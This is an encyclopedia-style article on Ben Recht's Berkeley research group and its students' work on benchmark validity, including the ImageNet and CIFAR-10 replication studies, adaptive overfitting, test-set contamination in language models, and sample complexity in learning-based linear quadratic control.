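# Ben Recht's students and their work on evaluation, robustness and control

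## Recht's research group at Berkeley

Benjamin Recht is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on machine learning and optimization. In the late 2010s, a group of doctoral students and postdocs around him began to test assumptions that their field mostly took on trust. Some asked whether models that score high on a well-known dataset also do well on new data. Others asked how much data an engineer must collect before a computer can safely control a machine whose physics has not been modeled. Recht has since become a critic of claims about artificial general intelligence that rest on benchmark scores. But Ludwig Schmidt, who ran many of the group's experiments, was building a benchmark for AI agents in May 2026 while on the technical staff of the AI company Anthropic (Schmidt, 2026, *Data for training and evaluating agents*). So it is not obvious how much Recht's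 collaborators share his doubts, or who influenced whom.

Recht came to evaluation from mathematics, where he worked on optimization, which means finding the inputs that make some quantity as small as possible, and on matrix completion, which means filling in a table when most of its entries are missing. The usual example is a table of film ratings. Few people have rated any given film, but if tastes vary along only a handful of dimensions, the table has low rank, and the known ratings can determine the missing ones. His students also started with these subjects. Tu (2026), in a curriculum vitae, lists a 2016 paper on low-rank matrices with Recht and Max Simchowitz, then in the first year of a PhD. Simchowitz also lists a paper from that year, with Recht and others, on why gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, ends up at minimizers.

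Recht now writes the blog *arg min*. In March 2026 Princeton University Press published his book *The Irrational Decision*, a history of optimization, game theory, statistical testing and machine learning. According to the KPFA radio programme *Against the Grain*, Recht uses that history to explain how computers came to make decisions in medicine, the economy and government.

### The students and postdocs

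Theses are a better guide than co-authorship to who supervised whom, because Recht has also written papers with people he never advised. Dean (2021), in *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, names Recht as committee chair. Mania (2020), in *The sample complexity of simple reinforcement learning*, lists two chairs, Recht and Michael Jordan, another machine learning professor at Berkeley. Roelofs, in *Measuring Generalization and Overfitting in Machine Learning*, lists Recht and James Demmel as advisors. Schmidt took his PhD at MIT and came to Berkeley as a postdoc, according to Stanford University's profile *Ludwig Schmidt*, so he was never Recht's student. A dash in the table marks an open cell.

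| Name | Role in the group | Supervisors | Thesis or main topic | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig Schmidt | Postdoc | Recht and Moritz Hardt | Datasets and evaluation | Assistant professor, Stanford; technical staff, Anthropic |
| Rebecca Roelofs | PhD student | Recht and James Demmel | *Measuring Generalization and Overfitting in Machine Learning* | — |
| Vaishaal Shankar | Student | — | New test sets for image classifiers | — |
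| Horia Mania | PhD student, to 2020 | Michael Jordan and Recht | *The sample complexity of simple reinforcement learning* | Quantitative researcher, Citadel Securities |
| Sarah Dean | PhD student, to 2021 | Recht | *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* | Assistant professor, Cornell |
| Stephen Tu | PhD student, to 2019 | Recht | *Sample Complexity Bounds for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* | Assistant professor, University of Southern California |
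| Max Simchowitz | PhD student, to 2021 | Recht and Michael Jordan | Learning in control and other sequential problems | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |

Mania has left academic research for finance. The others whose current posts are known still work on versions of their Berkeley research. Simchowitz's *Generative Control, Action Chunking, and Moravec's Paradox* (2026) studies why physical action is so much harder for robots to learn than text is for language models. Dean's fellowship project combines control theory with causal inference to detect harms from recommendation systems and chatbots (AI2050, *Sarah Dean*).

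"Berkeley evaluation school" is an informal label for these people and their collaborators, not the name of an institute. The closest they came to naming themselves was Modest Yachts. Dean thanks "the entire Modest Yachts slack", a chat group, for entertainment and information, and names Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, who worked on image classifiers, among others. Mania lists ModestYachts alongside Berkeley's official laboratories. The group's code for rebuilding image test sets is also in a public repository under that name.

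Moritz Hardt, then Recht's colleague on the Berkeley faculty, also helped lead the group. He and Recht jointly supervised Schmidt's postdoc, and he sat on Dean's thesis committee. Hardt was most involved in the work on fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly, and Dean credits him with introducing her to the subject. The best-known paper from this work, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), appears in Simchowitz's publication list with five authors, including Dean, Simchowitz and Hardt. Recht is not an author, and any influence he had on the fairness papers was indirect.

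### Who did the work, and who taught whom

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the group's most famous paper. A footnote under the list of authors reads, "Authors ordered alphabetically. Ben did none of the work." The researchers made new test images for two standard collections of labelled pictures, and every model they tried scored lower on these than on the original test images.

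In machine learning, the first author is normally the person who did the most work. This paper lists its authors alphabetically, with Recht ahead of Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, so most people who cite it cite it under his name. The footnote saying he did none of the work is presumably in part a joke, since a professor who argues over the question and the results has contributed something. But there is no reason to doubt it as a description of the experiments, which were laborious. For one of the two datasets, two of the graduate students on the paper went through the candidate images by hand, a job done by paid student labelers for the original dataset.

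Hardt and Recht jointly supervised John Miller. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) thanks Recht, a theorist by training, for "pushing me to eschew theoretical abstraction for grounded empirical work". He calls Schmidt "a de facto third advisor" during the later years of the PhD, recalls Schmidt's readiness to take on the dullest details of a project, and says Schmidt's demands for rigour permanently changed how he approached science. He credits Hardt with his interest in statistical validity, which became half the subject of the thesis. On the evaluation side, then, the push to do experiments came at least partly from Recht, while Schmidt, a postdoc, set much of the standard for how to do them.

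Recht's students in control also learned from other mentors. Dean says it is hard to imagine her research without Recht, who offered "wisdom, relevant references, and abundant hot takes" and showed her that she did not have to pick one field. But much of her thesis depends on a mathematical framework for designing controllers under uncertainty that came from Nikolai Matni, who joined the group as a postdoc and, she says, patiently taught it to the rest of them. Simchowitz, on a personal home page, credits Recht and Jordan and also names two mentors from outside Berkeley's faculty, Elad Hazan at Princeton and Kevin Jamieson, now at the University of Washington.

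Some people worked on both control and evaluation. Mania wrote his thesis on control but worked with Miller, Schmidt, Hardt and Recht on why reusing test sets does less harm than statisticians feared. His paper list shows that after leaving for MIT, he studied another puzzle from the image experiments with a new co-author, Suvrit Sra, and without Recht.

Thesis acknowledgements rarely criticise an advisor, so general praise in them is weak evidence of influence. Specific credit is stronger evidence, and here it suggests that Recht, Hardt and two postdocs all influenced the students, and that one student influenced another. It does not settle whether Recht drew the group into evaluation or the group drew him. A sceptical sentence in a paper by Schmidt or Roelofs did not necessarily begin with Recht, and his former students do not necessarily share his later opinions.

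### Test sets and how they can mislead

A benchmark is a shared dataset or set of tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that researchers use to compare models. Miller traces the practice to the 1980s, when Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, and the speech researcher Fred Jelinek pushed for common tasks with numerical scores. They hoped to rid evaluation of showmanship and give funders a concrete measure of progress. The practice worked, at least by its own measure. The best accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, rose from 63 percent in 2012 to 91 percent by the time Miller wrote.

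Suppose a developer has 1,000 correctly labeled photographs of cats and dogs, all taken by pet owners on their phones. She trains a model on 800 of them. Because the model may have memorized those, she tests it on the other 200, which are called the test set or holdout set. The model labels 180 of the 200 correctly, so she reports an accuracy of 90 percent. With so few test photographs, the figure is partly luck (the 95 percent margin of error is about 4 points either way), but nothing biases it up or down.

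That holds if she uses the test set once. Now suppose she trains 100 variants of the model and reports only the best score. Suppose also that the variants are all equally good, each correct on 90 percent of pet owners' photographs. If their mistakes are independent, the luckiest will score about 95 percent on these 200 photographs. She announces a 5-point improvement, which vanishes on the next batch of photographs. She never trained on the test photographs, but using them to choose a variant was enough to inflate its score.

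This is adaptive overfitting, in which scores rise because people choose or tune their models by repeatedly using the same test set. Real developers usually don't train 100 variants blindly but look at the score, change something, and look again. On a public benchmark, thousands of researchers do this for years with the same few thousand examples. The textbook guarantees for a test set assume that nobody reuses it this way. Miller quotes a warning by the statistician Trevor Hastie and colleagues that the measured error of the final model can be far too low. If all 100 variants make nearly the same mistakes, however, their scores go up and down together, so there is no lucky outlier to pick and most of the inflation disappears. Mania, Miller and their co-authors later developed this into a formal argument.

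Distribution shift is a different problem, and a fresh test set does not fix it. It is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model is later used on. If an animal shelter runs the developer's model on pictures from its ceiling cameras, which are dim and show the animals from above, accuracy might fall to 80 percent. Even if the developer used her 200 photographs exactly once, they came from phones, so they could not show how well the model would work on ceiling-camera pictures. Miller's real examples are systems for detecting pneumonia or sepsis that failed badly at one hospital after developers trained them on another's records.

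Miller separates the two problems by distinguishing two kinds of validity, and a benchmark can have one without the other. Statistical validity is the extent to which a score reflects how the model does on more data of exactly the same kind. External validity is the extent to which the result holds for other data and settings. Adaptive overfitting damages statistical validity, and distribution shift threatens external validity.

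When a model does worse on new data, the drop can have either cause, or both, plus some bad luck. Recht and colleagues wrote this down as a sum. Let $L$ stand for a model's error rate. $S$ is the original test set and $D$ the whole population of examples from which it came; $S'$ and $D'$ are the new test set and its population. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

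The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the second is the distribution gap, and the third, which they call the generalization gap, is ordinary sampling error. For example, the developer's lucky variant is wrong on 5 percent of her test photographs, 10 percent of pet owners' photographs generally, 20 percent of all the shelter's pictures, and 21 percent of a sample of the shelter's pictures. Of the 16-point increase in error between her test set and that sample, 5 points come from choosing the variant by the test set, 10 from the ceiling cameras, and 1 from chance.

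The equation is true because its middle terms cancel. It is hard to use because the developer sees only the 5 and the 21. The two figures in the middle are averages over every possible picture of a kind, including those nobody has taken, so she can't observe them. A large new test set makes the chance term small. With 10,000 images, as in the group's ImageNet experiment, the 95 percent margin of error is at most about 1 point. The other two gaps are still combined, and testing a single model can't separate them. Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar needed many models, older and newer, because researchers had had far longer to tune the newer ones against the same test set.

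## Testing image classifiers on new data

Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar ran their test on two of the most widely used image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. ImageNet has a thousand classes, 118 of them breeds of dog. Researchers had tuned models against both for almost ten years, so any serious harm from reusing a test set should have shown up here. On new images, the models' absolute scores dropped but their rankings held up. Most of the models date from 2012 to 2020, so the scores are now out of date. Researchers still disagree about whether rankings also hold up for language models.

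### Building the new test sets

The creators of the datasets had not kept extra test images in reserve, so the group collected new ones by repeating the original process as closely as it could. CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword so that the new test set could match the original mix. The most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", for example, so a test set full of passenger jets would not have been comparable.

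To build CIFAR-10.1, they kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, which covered more than 95 percent of the original dataset. One author picked about 9,000 candidates from the leftover pictures, and another threw out any that were unclear or broke the original labeling instructions. They drew about 2,000 of the remaining pictures in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates of anything already in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the pictures until the set was complete, so no model could affect which ones they chose.

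For ImageNet, they went back to the photo site Flickr and took pictures from around the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and clicked the ones that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who clicked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the group could estimate selection frequencies for those too. The group then chose ten new pictures per class with a matching spread of selection frequencies. These 10,000 pictures make up the main version of ImageNetV2.

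### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Recht and colleagues measured accuracy drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They estimated that the ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both ImageNet test sets. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2 percent on the new images, so the change in their order means little.

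A straight line describes the ImageNet results well. In percentages,

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

ResNet-152, a popular network, scored 78.3 percent on the original test set. Multiplying that by 1.11 and subtracting 20.2 gives a prediction of 66.7 percent for the new images. The network scored 67.0 percent on them.

The slope of this line is the group's main evidence about adaptive overfitting. The drop in accuracy is too large to be chance, which leaves the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap as explanations. Suppose a later model beats an earlier one by 10 points on the original test set, and 4 of those points come from years of tuning to those pictures. Its lead on new pictures should shrink to 6 points. If this pattern were general, the line's slope would be about 0.6. Instead, the later models lost the least accuracy, even though they had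 the most opportunity to overfit. A 10-point lead on the original ImageNet test set became about 11 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69, it became about 17.

Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap. They acknowledged that if test-set reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the slope would look the same, and only a new test set drawn from exactly the original population could reveal the inflation.

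### How the choice of images changed the scores

The group built two other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using different rules for selection frequency. They checked all three by hand for wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
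| Take the ten most-selected pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

So a choice that most readers of a paper would never notice moved the average score by 14 points, which is about the full range of scores among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. A score like "78 percent on ImageNet" therefore seems to depend on more than the model.

A small mistake in matching selection frequencies could also produce a large drop in accuracy. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued that this happened. Their analogy is a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their results match those of the rigged coins, but they will land heads only half the time on the next flip. Ten workers' clicks are similarly noisy, and the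 raw Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures, so some of them got high selection frequencies by chance. ImageNet's creators had already removed most unclear pictures from the original dataset.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers, who selected pictures from the old test set 85.2 percent of the time on average and pictures from the new one 80.7 percent. The original group had measured averages of 71 and 73 percent. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the remaining noise, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point average drop were still unexplained, and the slope fell to 1.01 (±0.09).

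This is a good objection to the size of the drop. Engstrom and colleagues also found the bias in the original group's own data. When they matched pictures using clicks from five workers instead of the ten the group had used, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their account predicts. The correction also weakens the slope argument, because later models no longer gain more on the new pictures than on the old. Still, serious adaptive overfitting should push the slope well below 1, and the corrected slope is 1.01. The models also don't look robust after the correction. On these figures, their accuracy was about 8 points lower on pictures that crowdworkers clicked about 5 points less often.

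The new pictures may be harder for people as well as models. To check, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared models with five people, all co-authors, on 1,000 pictures from each test set. About a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one correct label. For example, one picture's official label is "picket fence", but the fence stands behind a groom in a bow tie and a woman in a gown. The researchers therefore counted any correct label as right, instead of only the official one.

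Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than 1 point, while the models lost 5 to 8. The best person scored 97.3 percent on the original set and 96.5 on the new one, while one of the strongest models, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5 to 89.6. All five people had trained for the task, and three of them had annotated the test pictures earlier, though they then stayed away from the data for six months. The other two had never seen the pictures, and their scores held steady as well. So the new pictures were harder for the models but not for trained people. These results cast doubt on the claims of superhuman accuracy that date from 2015, when the best models were 3 to 9 points behind these five people.

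If models have learned the quirks of ImageNet's labeling, testing them on new images whose labels share those quirks won't reveal it. Beyer (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabeled the original test images more carefully and found that recent models had improved substantially less than they appeared to under the old labels.

### Why reusing test sets did so little harm

In both image experiments, the group could not fully separate adaptive overfitting from distribution shift. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner test because it splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every entry and can tune against it, but the private score stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. There should be no distribution shift between the two parts, so the difference between the scores estimates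 only the adaptivity gap.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, applied this idea to 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. It looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, public and private scores rose together almost one for one, and the exception did not have a truly random split. Among the top tenth of entries in the four largest competitions, the two scores differed by at most about 1 point, and not always in the direction that overfitting predicts. The few other outliers mostly had tiny test sets, such as one with 90 public examples and one with recordings from only seven people.

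The most fine-grained statistical tests found more small differences than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably took place, but too little to matter much. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a rough guide. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a later study of a related problem, had more mixed results. It examined automated searches for the best model settings and found no overtuning in about 60 percent of them. In the rest, the search picked a worse setting because of a lucky score.

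Theory had suggested that reusing a test set could do far more damage. If a developer fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them on $n$ examples, the largest error in their scores should be around $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If she keeps adjusting models in response to their scores, it can reach $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 models and 10,000 examples, these errors are about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constants.

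Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, attributed part of the discrepancy to the models' similarity. Two models that are each right 75 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or about 62 percent, of examples. For 66 real ImageNet models, the average across pairs would also have been 62 percent if their mistakes were independent, but it was actually 85 percent. This similarity makes it less likely that one model will score unusually well by chance. By a standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures are enough to evaluate about 257,000 models with every score within 1 percentage point of its true value, at 95 percent confidence. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

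The fourfold figure applies to models chosen in advance, but the worry is about models that developers choose after seeing scores. To cover those, Mania and colleagues must also assume that a fairly small collection of models can stand in for everything the developer might try. They regard model similarity as one explanation among several. Hardt and the computer scientist Avrim Blum had proposed another, that researchers mostly pay attention only when a model beats the previous record, and so learn little about the test set from the models that fail to.

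Miller then applied the replication idea to text. SQuAD is a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and picks out the answer to a question. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues had crowdworkers write new questions about Wikipedia, as in the original, and about three other sources. They tested more than 100 models using F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a correct one. On the new Wikipedia questions, scores differed from the old ones by only 1.5 points on average. The slope of new scores against old was 0.92, and a slope below 1 could indicate slight overfitting, but years of competition had not made the leaderboard meaningless.

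Model scores fell much more when the source of the text changed. They dropped 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The human comparison group, again made up of authors, dropped 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Miller concluded in his thesis that benchmark results are usually statistically valid and that their main problem is external validity.

### The linear trend and its exceptions

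If accuracy on new data mostly follows from accuracy on old data, then a model that does better on shifted data may simply be a better model overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed to measure what is left over. They call it effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the original test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. $\beta$ is the linear trend for ordinary models, so $\beta(\text{acc}_1)$ is the expected accuracy on the shifted set. By the ImageNet formula above, ResNet-152 has an effective robustness of 67.0 minus 66.7, or 0.3 points, which is close to zero.

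"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as added noise or artificial fog, and others used unmodified pictures from new sources. Many of the models had been trained specifically for robustness, which often helped with the synthetic changes but rarely with the natural ones. On slightly different frames of the same video, models trained to resist deliberately misleading pixels scored 6.7 points higher than their standard ImageNet accuracy would predict. But the training had lowered their overall accuracy so much that they still scored 8.5 points below comparable ordinary models on those frames.

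Only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural shifts, and only slightly. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection, fell slightly below the trend. More data alone was evidently not enough, and Schmidt pursued this point in his later work on datasets.

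To test how general the trend is, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), from older nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and ran 100,000 evaluations. (Miller's thesis gives the number of models as more than 100,000, which is only possible if it includes snapshots saved during training.) They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, where a rise from 98 to 99 percent takes up more space than a rise from 50 to 51. A straight line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on a second replication of it accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation among models. For satellite pictures from later years, the figure was 98.4 percent. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line.

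Recht and colleagues had already sketched how such a line could arise. Give each picture a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and give each model a skill $s$. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty in a suitable way, the model's accuracy on the probit scale is

$$\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

A new test set changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but not the model's skill $s$. The accuracies on the old and new test sets are then both linear functions of $s$, so they are linear functions of each other. This sketch assumes that a single number captures how good a model is, and the trend fails where that assumption seems least likely to hold.

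The most worrying failure involves Camelyon17, a dataset of breast tissue slides. Models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on slides from a new one, so the original score was almost useless for choosing among them. With one kind of random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the line relating original and new accuracy accounted for only 44 percent of the variation, though this rose to 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the other models.

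Taori and colleagues found that the line relating scores on familiar data to scores on new data bent when the test set contained only pictures that the network ResNet-50 had got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance, and stronger ones improved steeply. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the trend, so that models that score higher on familiar data score lower on new data.

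### Language models and leaked test data

The image experiments were about developers who tune against a test set, which gives them one score per attempt. Language models can have a worse problem. Their developers train them on huge amounts of web text, and benchmark questions are on the web, sometimes with the answers. The Kaggle and ImageNet results don't show that training on those pages is harmless.

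Whether test data has leaked depends partly on how a leak is defined. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test questions, rewordings with the same meaning, and other examples from the same source. The last category is broad enough to include CIFAR-10's own training set. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) separates leaked questions from heavy training on a benchmark's type of task, which can raise a score without a leak.

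Training on test data can inflate a model's absolute score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on small language models whose training text included varying numbers of copies of the test set from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Their scores rose because they memorized the test set, and they showed no sign of being better at mathematics. Even one copy lowered the models' prediction error below the minimum that training on uncontaminated data could ever reach. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

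The evidence conflicts on whether leaked test questions change model rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports a result much like ImageNet's, in which leaked questions raise scores but seldom change the order of the models. It relies partly on 74 versions of one older model, Llama 2, most of them deliberately trained on known amounts of leaked questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some publicly released base models (models before their final round of training) could reproduce whole test questions along with the reference answers. Giving those questions zero credit cut some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

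If every developer's training data contains about the same leaked questions, all the scores rise together and the models keep their order. This was roughly true of image classifiers, which shared a training set and made similar mistakes. The order changes if one developer's data contains far more of the test than another's. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found that models differ substantially in how much cues related to a benchmark affect their scores, which makes uneven inflation more likely today. Unless the questions are new, a current language model's high rank is therefore weaker evidence than an ImageNet classifier's was in 2019.

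## Learning to control systems, and fairness over time

Each action a controller takes changes the state from which the next one starts, so a small error can grow over time, whereas an image classifier's labels don't affect the next picture it receives. Recht's students in control studied this feedback in machines, and some later studied it in lending and recommendation, where decisions change a population of people.

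### The linear quadratic regulator

The group's standard problem was the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which means steering a linear system at the lowest cost. The system follows the state equation

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, such as a machine's position and speed measured from a target. $u_t$ is the control input, such as the force of a motor, and $w_t$ is random noise. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, and $B$ describes how inputs change it. The controller tries to minimize the long-run average of

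$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$$

where $Q$ sets the price of being off target and $R$ the price of effort. Because the cost is quadratic, twice the deviation costs four times as much.

The problem has a classical solution when $A$ and $B$ are known. The best input is always $u_t = Kx_t$, where $K$ comes from solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. The group studied the case where $A$ and $B$ are unknown.

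In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017), Dean, Mania and colleagues proposed the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) as a baseline for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such programs had recently beaten people at Go and video games, and researchers hoped to use them in self-driving cars. But there was almost no theory of how well any method could control a physical system with a given amount of data. In LQR the best possible cost is known, so researchers can measure how far a method falls short of it. LQR should also be an easy case, since a program can learn the dynamics from any state and needn't search for informative ones.

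### Designing for the error in the model

The obvious approach, certainty equivalence, is to estimate the system from data and then control it as if the estimate were exact. A one-dimensional version of the group's test system shows how this can fail. In it, $A = 1.01$ and $B = 1$, so a deviation grows by 1 percent a step without intervention. The weights $Q = 0.001$ and $R = 1$ penalize effort much more heavily than deviation. The best controller cancels about 4.2 percent of the deviation at each step, which is enough to shrink it.

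Suppose noisy data lead an engineer to estimate $A$ as 0.90. If that were right, deviations would die out on their own, so the optimal controller would cancel only about 0.5 percent of each deviation per step. With that controller, a deviation in the real system would still grow by about 0.5 percent a step, and after 1,000 steps it would be more than 200 times as large.

Dean and colleagues therefore built the uncertainty into the design. They run $N$ separate experiments, feeding random inputs into the system from rest, and fit $A$ and $B$ by least squares. They then bound the error in these estimates and look for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over every system within those bounds. If the engineer knows that her 0.90 is accurate to within 0.15, her controller must also stabilize a system with $A = 1.05$. It must therefore cancel more than 5 percent of the deviation, which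 stabilizes the real system too. With matrices, this worst-case problem is hard to solve directly. The framework that Matni had brought to the group replaces it with a tractable problem, but makes the design somewhat more cautious.

For a system with $n$ state variables and $p$ inputs, they proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate of $B$ is off by no more than a small amount $e$ if

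$$N \ge \frac{256\,(n+2p)}{e^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\right)^2 \ln\frac{36}{\delta}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the size of the noise and $\sigma_u$ the size of the random inputs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many experiments. The bound for $A$ is similar but also depends on how strongly inputs and noise move the system in its least responsive direction. A system that amplifies inputs is therefore easier to learn, whereas earlier theory had suggested that the most stable systems were the easiest. The extra cost, relative to the best possible, then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(n+p)/N}$.

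The bound describes how the error shrinks much better than how large it is. With three states, three inputs, and noise as large as the inputs, the bound requires about 1.5 million experiments to guarantee an error below 0.1 in $B$ with 95 percent confidence. In practice, an engineer would use the bootstrap, which Dean and colleagues also describe. She would simulate the estimated system many times, compute a new estimate from each simulation, and see how much the estimates vary. In their simulations, controllers that ignored the error often failed to stabilize the system even with abundant data, while the cautious method succeeded with few observations.

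### When ignoring the error costs less

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) seems to contradict this, although all three had worked on the earlier paper. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the estimates of $A$ and $B$. The cautious controller's extra cost is guaranteed to be at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. For certainty equivalence, they proved that the extra cost is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

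In the one-dimensional system, if the engineer estimates $A$ as 1.00 instead of 1.01, the cost under certainty equivalence is about 7.3 percent higher than under the best controller. If she halves the error, with an estimate of 1.005, the extra cost falls to about 1.7 percent. It falls this quickly because cost, plotted against $K$, is flat at its lowest point, so a slightly wrong $K$ adds very little. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, a hundred times more data cuts the guaranteed bound on the extra cost a hundredfold under certainty equivalence, but only tenfold under the cautious method.

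The size of the error explains the apparent conflict. Certainty equivalence is guaranteed to keep the system stable only if the error is much smaller than the cautious controller's guarantee requires. An engineer should therefore design for the error until there is enough data to ignore it.

Both results assume that she collects all her data first. When a system learns while it runs, its mistakes add to its total cost. Researchers measure this as regret, the total cost over $T$ steps minus the best controller's cost. The regret of an earlier method by Dean and others grew like $T^{2/3}$. Mania and his co-authors reduced this to about $\sqrt{T}$ by using certainty equivalence, adding a little random noise to the inputs and updating the estimates along the way. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million steps would be 1,000 instead of 10,000.

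Some researchers hoped for regret that grows only like a power of $\log T$, which would be far smaller. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can achieve it. Suppose the controller always sets $u_t = -0.5x_t$. A system with $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ then halves its state at each step, but so does one with $A = 1.1$ and $B = 1.2$. No amount of data from this controller can tell the two apart, even though they need different controllers. To learn which system it has, the program must depart from what it believes is best, and that costs something. With $d_x$ state variables and $d_u$ inputs, the lowest achievable regret grows like

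$$\sqrt{d_u^2\, d_x\, T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Certainty equivalence with simple random noise achieves this rate, so cleverer exploration has almost nothing left to gain.

This result is good news for linear control, but it may not hold for other reinforcement learning problems. Simchowitz and Foster point out that in those problems, the same simple exploration can need exponentially more time as tasks get longer.

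### Random search as a baseline

The group also examined how other researchers measured progress. Much of reinforcement learning then relied on MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a few standard tasks in which a body, such as a humanoid or a "half cheetah", learns to move. Developers trained neural networks on these tasks with increasingly complicated methods. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht looked for the simplest method that would work.

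Their policy (the rule that turns states into actions) was a single matrix, with no neural network. To improve it, the program picks $N$ random directions $\delta_k$, changes the matrix $M$ a little both ways along each, and compares the rewards $r$:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

The constant $\nu$ sets the size of the trial changes, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The basic method is at least 50 years old. The researchers added three refinements, including rescaling the states and discarding the least promising directions.

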